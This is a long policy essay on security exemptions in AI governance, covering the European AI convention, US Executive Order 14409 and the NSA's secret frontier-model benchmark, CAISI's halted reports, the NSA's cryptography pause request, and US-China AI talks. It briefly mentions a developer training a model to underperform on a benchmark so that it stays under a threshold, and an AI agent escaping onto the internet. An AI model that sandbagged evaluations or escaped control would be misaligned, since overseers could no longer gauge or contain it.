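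Human rights law still binds an intelligence service that uses the exemption. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state that interferes with privacy, expression or assembly must have a basis in law and show that the interference is necessary in a democratic society. The European Court of Human Rights also considers whether the interference is proportionate, though Babická and Giacomin note that it has given governments more latitude in some security cases than in others. A service that ran facial recognition on every demonstration without any legal basis would therefore violate the older convention, regardless of what the AI treaty permitted. The exemption does free the service from newer duties to assess a system's risks in advance and make information available to the people it affects. Without that information, many of them will never know they have grounds for complaint.

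The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) says that the EU should implement the convention only through the AI Act and other existing EU law, and describes the convention's exemptions for national security and military work as aligned with the AI Act's. For EU members, joining the convention therefore adds no new supervision of intelligence services. The European Parliament approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

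The convention was still not in force in late 2026. In October, the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified. Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), and the Council of Europe's November list showed no further ratifications by the 26th. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, followed by a three-month wait, as Eunews reported when it opened for signature. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the convention still needed three more ratifications, at least two of them from Council of Europe members. If all three had arrived in December, it would have entered into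 force on 1 April 2027.

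## American AI rules and the NSA's role in testing frontier models

The United States has no general AI statute like the EU's, so its exemptions for defence and intelligence work are scattered across executive orders and White House memoranda. Most of them rely on the term "national security system", which means a government information system used for intelligence, cryptology, military command or weapons. Ordinary payroll or logistics software generally does not count, even at the Pentagon.

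President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI left AI in national security systems to a separate memorandum. In March 2024, the White House budget office told agencies to publish yearly lists of their AI uses and to add safeguards where a use could affect people's rights or safety. Its rules also excluded AI in national security systems, and they exempted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from listing any individual uses.

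The separate memorandum came out in October 2024 with a framework of rules for military and intelligence AI. The framework banned a few uses, such as removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and required testing and oversight for other risky ones. Agencies had to send a yearly inventory of the risky uses to the president's national security adviser, and an agency's chief AI officer could waive the safeguards for a particular system. The public could read the rules but could not find out which systems they governed or how often officials waived them. Outsiders learn even less about an exempt service under the EU AI Act.

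President Trump revoked Biden's order on returning to office in January 2025 and ordered a review of everything done under it, which left the memorandum's standing uncertain. The budget office replaced its rules that April but kept both exemptions. The definition of a national security system is in a statute, so these changes did not affect it.

These exemptions concern the government's own systems. For companies' frontier models, the most capable of their time, the 2024 memorandum made a civilian body in the Commerce Department the main contact for voluntary testing. It also told the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, to develop classified tests of how well models could help with cyberattacks. The civilian body, which Trump's officials renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could publish its findings. So the NSA already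 had a role in testing before 2026, but it worked alongside testers who did some of their work in public.

### What Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark to test for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to design a voluntary framework for companies to submit their models.

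| Task | Responsible | Consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Build the benchmark and design the framework | Treasury; NSA, for the Department of War (the Pentagon); the cybersecurity agency CISA, for Homeland Security | National Cyber Director, for the White House chief of staff; the president's science adviser; the standards institute NIST, for Commerce |
| Determine what is a "covered frontier model" | NSA director | National Cyber Director; science adviser; CISA director; others from the Department of War |

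The Commerce Department has only a consultative role in the first task and no role in the second. The order does not mention CAISI, which is part of NIST.

The order is unclear about exactly what the NSA director determines. "Such a determination" follows a clause about setting the threshold at which a model becomes covered, so it could refer to the threshold, a decision about a particular model, or both. In each case, the director makes the final decision, because the director only has to consult the others. The order sets no standard of evidence for the decision and gives companies no way to appeal.

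A company with a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the company plans to release it to "other trusted partners", organisations that get the model early, partly to protect critical infrastructure. The 30 days are counted back from that early release, not the public one. If a company wants a bank to have its model on 1 October, the government's access starts on 1 September at the earliest, and the public may wait until well after October. The government also helps the company choose the partners, which gives officials some influence over who can use a commercial product first.

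The section ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House also denied in a social media post that it was overseeing AI models, and said such overreach would chill free speech and innovation.

Events that summer made the disclaimer less reassuring. De Mooy (2026) recounts in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and that OpenAI spent two weeks releasing GPT-5.6 only to a restricted group. Both happened before officials had finished the voluntary framework. Mondaq, which carries law firms' briefings, warned that participation could become nearly compulsory in practice, because a company that stayed out would risk reputational damage and closer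 scrutiny. But the NSA did not hold the power behind that pressure, since Commerce administers most American export controls and the order gives the NSA no means of stopping a release.

### The May draft

The June order was a second attempt. In May the White House abruptly withdrew an earlier version after technology executives had gathered for the signing ceremony, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). The best-documented change is the shorter review. Officials had considered 90 days, and Mondaq describes the 30-day period as the replacement.

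Cutting the review from 90 days to 30 looks like a concession to the companies. For a developer whose rivals release new models every few months, a 90-day wait could erase most of a model's lead, whereas 30 days might fit into testing the developer already planned to do. If the security agencies wanted the longer review, they failed to get it but still secured the secret benchmark and the NSA director's power to designate models. Such a bargain would resemble Carter's test-ban directive, in which the weapons laboratories failed to get the large experiments they wanted but shaped the terms of the ban.

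There is no good evidence that anyone struck this bargain. The companies may have objected to the longer review on their own, or Trump may have disliked it, since the published order opens by attacking "overly burdensome regulation". Comparing the NSA's powers in the withdrawn and published versions would help a great deal. If the withdrawn version put NIST in charge of the benchmark, someone moved the job to the security agencies within a few weeks. The government holds a seven-page draft dated 24 May and has refused to release it.

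### CAISI stops publishing

About a week after Trump signed the order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relays the story, which came from several people familiar with the matter. Press accounts attribute the instruction to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, who works in the White House and advises the president, and to other officials, but not to the NSA.

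Senator Ted Budd objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking them to let CAISI continue its work and publish as much of it as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, received only a copy, so Budd evidently thought the decision belonged to the White House.

Budd called the NSA's expertise "world-class" but argued that CAISI's publications also served national security. In September 2025 and May 2026, the centre had published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, warning American businesses about their security weaknesses. Publishing tests also helps academic and commercial researchers build better tests. Budd wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together, which is close to the arrangement of 2024.

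Budd also read the order as letting the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers, though the text seems to leave that decision to the three lead agencies together. On Budd's reading, a company that wanted to know why its model had failed the benchmark would have to persuade the NSA director, who had also designated the model, to share the assessment.

CAISI kept its other work despite a ban on publishing. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that, in private talks that began that summer, AI companies told both CAISI and the NSA about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. CAISI's staff could therefore go on advising the government, and the ban mainly hurt people outside government.

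The instruction has a plausible security rationale. If a report shows that a model can break into a certain kind of network, criminals learn which model to try. CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models posed less risk, since anyone could download the models and run similar tests. A narrower instruction could have exempted those evaluations. The blanket halt suggests that officials either wanted control over the whole subject or were in a hurry and had not yet worked out which reports were dangerous.

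### The framework stays secret

Officials finished the framework on time and showed it to a group of companies at the White House on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported the same day that the administration had no plans to publish it. According to Fortune (2026), the companies, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement. Smaller laboratories complained that they did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be.

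The framework exempted developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for the time being. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told the August meeting they might extend it to these developers, most of whom had not attended the preview. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, describes a coalition of left and right that wanted the text published, and argues that secrecy helps large companies, since a company that has read the rules can plan its next model around them while a competitor has to guess.

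Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, asked for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, the Commerce Department and the Treasury as defendants, but not the NSA. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. Within days, the science office released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost everything blacked out apart from the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions.

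Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to a few categories of document. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite an agreement between the two sides in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index that came with the government's letter:

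- The framework itself has seven pages and bears the date 31 July. The government cites national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileges for internal advice and presidential communications.
- The draft order of 24 May has another seven pages. The government cites only privilege for this one, and identifies it as the record dealing with the legal authority for the framework.
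- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, dated between 25 June and 17 September, that identify partners cleared for early access. The government says it derived the names from the companies' confidential customer lists.

Officials were approving early users about five weeks before the framework existed. According to De Mooy, they had approved roughly 100 organisations by early August, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them.

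Some of the government's reasons for withholding the framework are stronger than others. The names of early users are sensitive because a foreign spy service would want to know which banks and utilities hold an unreleased model. The privilege for internal advice fits a draft much better than rules the government already applies, and American courts generally do not let an agency use it to withhold its working law. But the separate privilege for presidential communications can cover finished documents, and a national security claim is harder still for a judge to reject.

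The framework is also only seven pages long, which leaves little room for a benchmark. It probably consists mostly of procedure, such as whom to contact, how long the review lasts and how officials must protect a company's model. The government maintains that it cannot separate any of this from the secret material. That is hard to believe, because the document has "voluntary" in its title and officials had already shown it to executives of competing companies.

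Nothing in the government's reply shows that the NSA was behind the refusal. The National Cyber Director's office sent the reply on behalf of all four defendants. The NSA contributed to the framework and could have privately insisted on secrecy, but the White House also had its own reasons to withhold the text. It had publicly denied overseeing AI models, and publishing the text might have made that denial hard to maintain.

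### The request to pause cryptography research

By the autumn of 2026, AI companies were making discoveries in cryptography, the NSA's oldest business. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics.

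The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Neither the companies nor the NSA had confirmed the request at that point.

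Reporters disagree about how far the companies complied. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all of them paused. A Reuters story, published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two anonymous sources who describe a pause at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One dates Anthropic's pause to October, and both say that Google's research nearly stopped in November.

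The joint statement announced no pause. The companies wrote that they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". The companies had reportedly just slowed down at the government's request, yet they defended their research as a way to give defenders time and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

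The NSA's fears were reasonable. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken the main encryption systems but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials worried that China might steal the unfinished work. If a method for breaking the encryption became public, nobody could withdraw it, and much of the world's banking and communication would stay exposed until engineers replaced the old systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

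The evidence from December mostly suggests that the NSA was not trying to keep the weaknesses unknown, though as a code-breaking agency it might have reason to. On 2 December it publicly urged a rapid move to post-quantum encryption, sooner than even the companies had expected. Every system that moves becomes harder for the NSA to read through the old weaknesses. A wish to exploit them could explain the pause in research, but it would be hard to reconcile with the public warning.

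The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two government notices issued that day. In one, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone warned of "a significant threat" to the encryption of sensitive information. The two are just about compatible, since a threat can be serious without being immediate. They may differ because each body softened what it disliked in the joint notice, or because the notices were written for different audiences. No one without access to the findings can tell which notice is more accurate.

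Reuters' sources said the NSA was considering proposals that went well beyond a pause, including security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography in the AI industry, limits on what commercial users could ask models to do, and a first look for the agency at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal rules or who would enforce them. American officials often require clearances for government contracts but have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. In the 1990s the government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption and eventually failed.

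Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, predicted another failure because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. Similarly, one source said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months and that, by some estimates, Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If progress in cryptography tracks general ability, a two-month halt would use up about two-thirds of that lead. That is a big assumption, because breaking codes also takes specialists and a great deal of computing power, so a laboratory that is 90 days behind in general may be much further behind in cryptography.

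### Secret thresholds and unseen mistakes

There is a strong case for keeping the benchmark's test problems secret. A benchmark for cyberattacks shows which attacks the government knows how to recognise, so a hostile state that had read it would concentrate on others. Some problems may also depend on unrepaired software flaws, which publication would reveal. Publication would also make the benchmark less reliable, because a developer who knew the problems could train a model to do badly on them and stay just under the threshold without losing its other abilities.

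De Mooy accepts most of this, but she argues that the government can keep test problems secret without keeping the rules secret. For decades, the United States published export control thresholds, such as the encryption key length above which a product needed review, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Officials could do the same for AI by publishing the kinds of ability that trigger a designation, or a rough screen based on the computing power used in training. Developers could then tell before training a model whether to expect a review.

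A training-compute threshold would be a crude screen. Earlier American proposals set it at 10²⁶ operations and the EU uses 10²⁵, but better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less compute, and a small amount of additional training can later change what a model does. De Mooy would therefore use the published threshold only to decide which models to examine, and would use classified tests to judge whether they are dangerous. She also wants each review to have a deadline, after which the company may release its model unless the government invokes a specific legal power. Other proposals include written reasons, an appeal to a different authority and yearly statistics.

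Statistics on the NSA's reviews would measure how busy the reviewers were, but not whether the benchmark works. Suppose the NSA examines 20 models in a year, four of which are dangerous, and its benchmark catches three of those four but also wrongly flags four of the 16 safe ones. The yearly report would show seven designations. It would show the same number if a perfect benchmark were applied in a year with seven dangerous models. To tell the two cases apart, someone outside the NSA has to examine the benchmark's problems and the models, and then track what happens after release.

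Cleared staff at CAISI, an inspector general or a congressional committee could check the NSA's tests without publishing any test problems. The strongest argument for such a check is the Air Force's overestimate of Soviet earthquakes during the test-ban talks, which went uncorrected for years because of secrecy. The NSA could make a similar mistake in good faith. A threshold set too low would delay companies, while one set too high would let a dangerous model reach the public with the government's apparent approval.

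Protect Democracy is more worried about favouritism. Its lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that criteria known only to a few powerful people are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". The group points out that the administration had already retaliated against AI companies for limiting how their technology could be used, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) treats the framework as rules the government now governs by, whatever its official name. Favouritism is much easier to hide in the choice of early users than in a technical score, so the withheld partner lists may matter more here than the benchmark.

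Congress could settle much of this by statute. One bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems. But a bill must pass both chambers and usually needs the president's signature, and Tsebelis would expect officials to keep their existing discretion under those conditions.

### A veto or a transfer of authority

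Executive Order 14409 does not look like an informal veto of the kind Dmitri Yazov used in 1990, when he objected to a disclosure about Sverdlovsk that another ministry had proposed and had the passage deleted. The president openly assigned a task to the NSA and two other bodies, and gave the NSA's director the most important decision in it. The Commerce Department lost influence over testing because the president preferred someone else, as presidents are entitled to do. Krasner's argument that presidents control their agencies by choosing which of them gets a task applies well here.

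The choice of the NSA was also defensible on its merits. VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models for dangerous abilities and to handle a sudden crisis in encryption. A president under no bureaucratic pressure might well have made the same decision. But a shortage of skills at other agencies does not explain the halt to CAISI's reports or the refusal to publish a mostly procedural framework. On the available evidence, the White House made both decisions.

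Still, the transfer gives the NSA many of the means by which agencies acquire informal vetoes, whether or not anyone planned it. The agency now produces the technical judgement on which the president relies, and because that judgement is classified, few others can examine it. If CAISI or the Commerce Secretary later wanted to publish a test result, the NSA could object that the result exposed part of the benchmark, and hardly anyone could dispute this.

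VandeHei writes that the NSA occasionally slows the release of new models, that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, and that the arrangement resembles "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, the order's disclaimer of licensing no longer describes what the government does. However, he does not name the models, and he says the administration, not the NSA, rejected them. Trump has since publicly put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the NSA and the other intelligence agencies, in charge of a task force on "super intelligence".

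The cryptography request is the closest this American record comes to an informal veto. The NSA apparently had no formal power to order the pause, but large companies stopped valuable work anyway. However, the companies had brought their findings to the government themselves, and Altman publicly supported the government's role. They may have agreed with the NSA about the danger, or thought that refusing would bring something worse, after a summer in which the government had shut down Anthropic's models for nineteen days. The request also restrained private research rather than blocking a government's promise to disclose. The NSA would be exercising a full veto if the White House wanted to publish or share such findings and the NSA prevented it.

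### Showing results to foreign governments

The US government can share tests with other governments while keeping them secret from the public. It routinely shares classified information with close allies, and the NSA has done so for longer than almost any other agency. A classified benchmark could therefore make it easier to give the British or Australian government a full account of a dangerous model, because allied officials with the right clearances could also see the test problems. CAISI's public reports never contained that much detail.

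Governments outside that circle are worse off. They used to be able to read CAISI's reports, and in the case of DeepSeek's models they could download the same model and repeat the tests. They can do neither when an American model is closed and its score is secret. If American officials told Beijing that a new model was below the danger threshold, Chinese officials would have to accept the threshold, the test and the score on trust. To persuade them, the Americans would have to give them some access to the test problems, which might reveal American methods of attack, or to the model, which they might copy. Inspections of missile plants involve the same trade-off between transparency and security.

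The president could order a disclosure despite the NSA's objections, because the president has the final say over most classified information. American negotiators could then show China a sample of the tests, or agree with China on a separate set that both countries may see. But the president would first have to ask how much harm the disclosure would do, and since June 2026 the director of the NSA has been the official best placed to answer.

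The proposed clearance rules would further restrict who could take part. American AI companies employ many foreign researchers, who would need exemptions or have to leave the work to Americans. One of Reuters' sources said the US government might classify results produced by some foreign cryptographers, who could then no longer read their own work. Their home governments would have little reason to accept American assurances about that research, and some reason to fund their own programmes.

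## The People's Liberation Army and AI talks between China and the United States

American negotiators who want limits on Chinese military AI mostly meet diplomats and trade officials, who cannot give orders to China's armed forces. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Communist Party and takes orders from the party's Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The foreign ministry belongs to the government, a separate hierarchy under the premier. China's defence ministry mainly handles contacts with foreign militaries and commands no troops.

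Xi stands above both hierarchies. If a Chinese diplomat promises that humans will control a certain weapon, the promise binds the PLA only once Xi or the commission has ordered the PLA to keep it. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published in July 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical knowledge to direct the PLA, or even the civilian bodies that manage AI. An American secretary of state cannot command troops either, but the National Security Council (NSC) in the White House is supposed to bring the State Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to a common position before talks begin.

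The PLA can also pass its own assessments of frontier AI directly to Xi, through small teams that the Central Military Commission's science and technology arm has run since 2018 in cities such as Shenzhen and Xi'an. The teams look for useful commercial inventions and connect them to military users. Soviet diplomats in the 1970s could not judge what an inspection would reveal because officers kept the facts from them, and Chinese diplomats may have the same problem.

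### The Pentagon's two requests

The most direct evidence that the PLA has blocked talks on AI comes from Gregory Allen, a former director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, a 2022 article for the Washington think tank CSIS, Allen wrote that the Pentagon twice asked the Chinese military to discuss the risks of military AI during his time at the centre, and that the PLA refused both times to put the subject on the agenda. The requests were unclassified, but the US government had never acknowledged them publicly.

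The main worry was accidental war. Allen imagines a Chinese early-warning system whose AI wrongly reports an American surprise attack, so that China strikes first while believing it is striking back. The United States cannot prevent such an error by testing its own systems. In March 2021, a commission that Congress had set up to study AI and national security recommended talks on this kind of risk.

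Prominent Chinese figures were asking for much the same thing. Zhou Bo, a PLA senior colonel, wrote in the New York Times in 2020 that the two countries would need more rules on AI, and Fu Ying, a senior legislator and former diplomat, published similar appeals. Allen thinks China was getting credit for proposing a dialogue without the drawbacks of holding one. The United States already disclosed much about how it managed the risks of military AI, so the PLA had little to gain by answering questions about its own methods.

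This account comes from one American participant, Allen, whose own department had made the requests. He gives no dates, names no Chinese officers and does not report their reasons. The refusals are credible, since many other American officials would have known if the story were false. But Allen could not tell who in Beijing had made the decision. An officer who keeps an item off an agenda may be protecting the PLA's secrets or following an instruction from Xi.

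Chinese leaders have also cut military contacts for reasons unrelated to AI. Beijing suspended several military channels in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It agreed to restore them only when Xi met President Biden in November 2023. A year later, China's defence minister declined to meet his American counterpart (Robertson, 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*), and Beijing blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. Such a dispute could easily have stopped a discussion of military AI even if no one in the PLA objected to the subject.

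The two militaries were talking again in 2026. In September, China's foreign ministry announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). A working group on the subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels for managing a crisis. The senior participants were Cynthia Carras, a Pentagon official responsible for China policy, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the PLA's office for foreign contacts, according to the Pentagon's summary in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The summary does not mention AI, but it is so short that the omission may mean little.

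Unofficial talks have lasted longer than official ones. R. David Edelman, who is featured in Brookings' *From Geneva*, has spent seven years in a dialogue between American and Chinese experts on AI and national security. The experts can test ideas that officials might later adopt, but they cannot make commitments for either military.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Between 2024 and 2026, officials from the two countries held two announced sessions on AI, and their leaders discussed it at four summits.

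| Meeting | Led for China | Led for the United States | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Foreign ministry, North America department | NSC and State Department | First official talks on AI |
| Lima, November 2024 | Xi | Biden | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Xi | Trump | Agreement to start a new dialogue |
| New York, September 2026 | Vice-Premier He Lifeng | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | First session of the new dialogue |
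| Washington, September 2026 | Xi | Trump | Channel for reporting AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Xi | Trump | Understanding on military decisions |

Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* lists no defence ministry in either delegation to the Geneva talks. China sent officials from its foreign, science and industry ministries, its economic planning agency, its internet regulator and the party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission. Sheehan believes the Americans came only from the NSC, the State Department and the Commerce Department, but is not certain. The Pentagon's absence matters less than the PLA's, because the NSC could bring the Pentagon's views into the American position. The Central Foreign Affairs Commission connected the Chinese delegation to the party leadership, but it does not command the PLA.

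Six months after the Geneva meeting, which neither country's defence ministry attended, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The aisafetychina newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* treats the Lima statement as a product of Geneva. But the statement required no inspections or new disclosures, and neither government had said it wanted software to decide on a nuclear launch. The statement is therefore weak evidence of what the PLA would accept if it had to give something up.

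The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of American president. Trump and Xi agreed on a new dialogue at their Beijing summit in May 2026, and China's foreign ministry announced it as a result of the summit. According to the Asia Society paper, Washington had issued no statement of its own by July. Bessent said that the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and might begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen weeks to begin.

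The talks began on 20 September in New York as part of a round of trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) names He Lifeng, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, but no military figure. A spokesman for China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), described the dialogue as part of the two countries' mechanism for economic and trade consultations.

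Later that week Trump and Xi endorsed the dialogue in Washington and agreed on a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American text refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Bessent suggested that later sessions might cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

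Two months later, the governments had not publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out. If a company's AI agent escaped onto the internet, a commerce official could probably deal with a warning about it. If the agent belonged to the PLA, the same official would have to ask the PLA what had happened and how much to admit. The PLA could then keep useful information out of the channel without ever opposing the channel itself.

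### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told an American television channel that the two had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the agreement meant that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

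The two versions differ greatly in scope. "Any military decisions" would include a drone choosing a target or a computer jamming a radar. The second version covers only the start of a major operation, which generals would be very unlikely to leave to software anyway.

Press reports of the military understanding are based on Bessent's remarks. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a vaguer agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and adds that the two leaders discussed superintelligence without discussing its definition. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Xi had already said in Washington in September that AI must develop under human control, but that general principle does not specify who may order an attack.

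Bessent may have accurately reported a private conversation, but a Chinese official could repeat Xi's words from September and still deny that China had promised anything about military operations. The Lima statement was narrower, but it was much firmer because the White House included it in the written record of the meeting.

Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work. Suppose software picks 200 targets and an officer approves them all in half an hour, or nine seconds each. The officer is involved in every decision but has little control over it. A serious agreement would have to define how much the officer must know and how much time the officer must have to reject a target. On Bessent's account, the leaders did not ask either military to change its systems or show them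 to anyone, so the agreement is not evidence that either leader overruled his generals.

### Expertise and authority in different offices

The Asia Society paper explains slow progress without assuming that anyone opposes the talks. It argues that in both capitals, the people with the power to make policy are not the ones who know how to test frontier models, a problem it calls the "expertise-authority gap". When leaders endorse a dialogue under these conditions, they get a channel for talking but no lasting process for turning talk into rules.

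In Washington, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has the most experience with companies' models but only advises. The NSA has far more influence and considerable technical skill, but the paper questions whether an intelligence agency belongs in the first rounds of a dialogue with China. The Energy Department is an exception to the American pattern. Since April 2024, its nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Biological, radiological and nuclear misuse may therefore be easier to discuss in technical exchanges than cyberattacks, since neither government wants such weapons to spread and each suspects the other of hacking.

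China divides the work differently. The internet regulator writes binding rules on AI and requires companies to register and test their models, but it has focused on political content and is only now paying more attention to cyberattacks and loss of control. The planning agency coordinates AI policy across ministries. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutes are skilled at evaluating models for dangerous abilities, and they belong to an association that Chinese experts present as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. But the association does no testing itself, and its members do not appear to have close enough ties with the security services to test models under classified conditions.

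Sheehan writes that the Chinese officials best able to talk to Americans often have little power at home, while powerful ones often lack the experience or the wish to deal with foreigners. He suggests a Chinese counterpart for each subject the dialogue might cover, such as the internet regulator for model testing or the science ministry for long-term research, but he does not suggest the PLA for any of them. He admits that outsiders can only make informed guesses about how agencies in Beijing compete for authority.

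The expertise-authority gap convincingly explains why technical talks are hard to sustain, but it explains less about talks on military AI. A promise to keep a human in charge of a weapon depends on orders, training and the design of a command post. The officers who run these things have both the knowledge and the authority, but they have been absent from the talks. The paper also blames the end of the Geneva channel mainly on the generalists who staffed it, but Trump's return to office would have endangered Biden's arrangements regardless of who attended.

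When too many agencies have an interest in a proposal, the result can be the same as a veto. If the internet regulator, the planning agency, the security ministries and the PLA all expect a say on what China discloses about a model, and nobody below Xi can settle the matter, the proposal may wait. After months of silence, an American negotiator might wrongly conclude that the PLA had rejected it.

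### Why China has said so little about its military AI

Calling the PLA's conduct an informal veto requires evidence that somebody else in the Chinese leadership wanted to discuss military AI and that the PLA prevented it. The appeals by Fu Ying and Zhou Bo come closest to such evidence, but Zhou was a PLA officer himself, and neither was setting government policy. The Chinese record contains nothing comparable to the Sverdlovsk case, where a Soviet foreign ministry draft and the defence minister's objection to it both survive.

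Xi's power over his officers, many of whom he has purged, also counts against a standing veto. In March 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences removed Liu Guozhi, who had led the Central Military Commission's science arm from 2016 to 2021, from its list of members. But a leader who can dismiss generals still depends on what they tell him, and Gorbachev overrode his General Staff partly with the help of experts who could check its claims. Purges may make it harder for Xi to get accurate information, because a frightened officer will hesitate to report that a weapon's software is unreliable. If the PLA has an informal veto, it probably exercises it through its advice to Xi and through details he has no time to examine.

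Xi's own preferences explain the events of 2026 fairly well. Within five months he agreed to an AI dialogue, an incident channel and a memorandum between the two militaries, and the PLA evidently did not stop him. At the White House in September he urged that AI remain "under human control", in the words of a Business Times headline (*‘Under human control’*, 2026). China also let a trade negotiator lead the talks, which keeps them close to the tariffs and chip restrictions that Beijing most wants to change. But this explanation would fit almost any outcome, because Xi is formally responsible for every important Chinese decision, and attributing one to him does little to show who persuaded him.

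A weaker power may also stay quiet to hide its weakness. Khrushchev resisted inspectors partly for this reason, and a united Chinese government could do the same. Bessent says China is probably many years behind in AI chips. If PLA officers explained how they test a targeting system, the Americans might learn which systems fail and under what conditions. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), former US officials recommend the talks partly because they would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officers could cite that argument as a reason not to take part.

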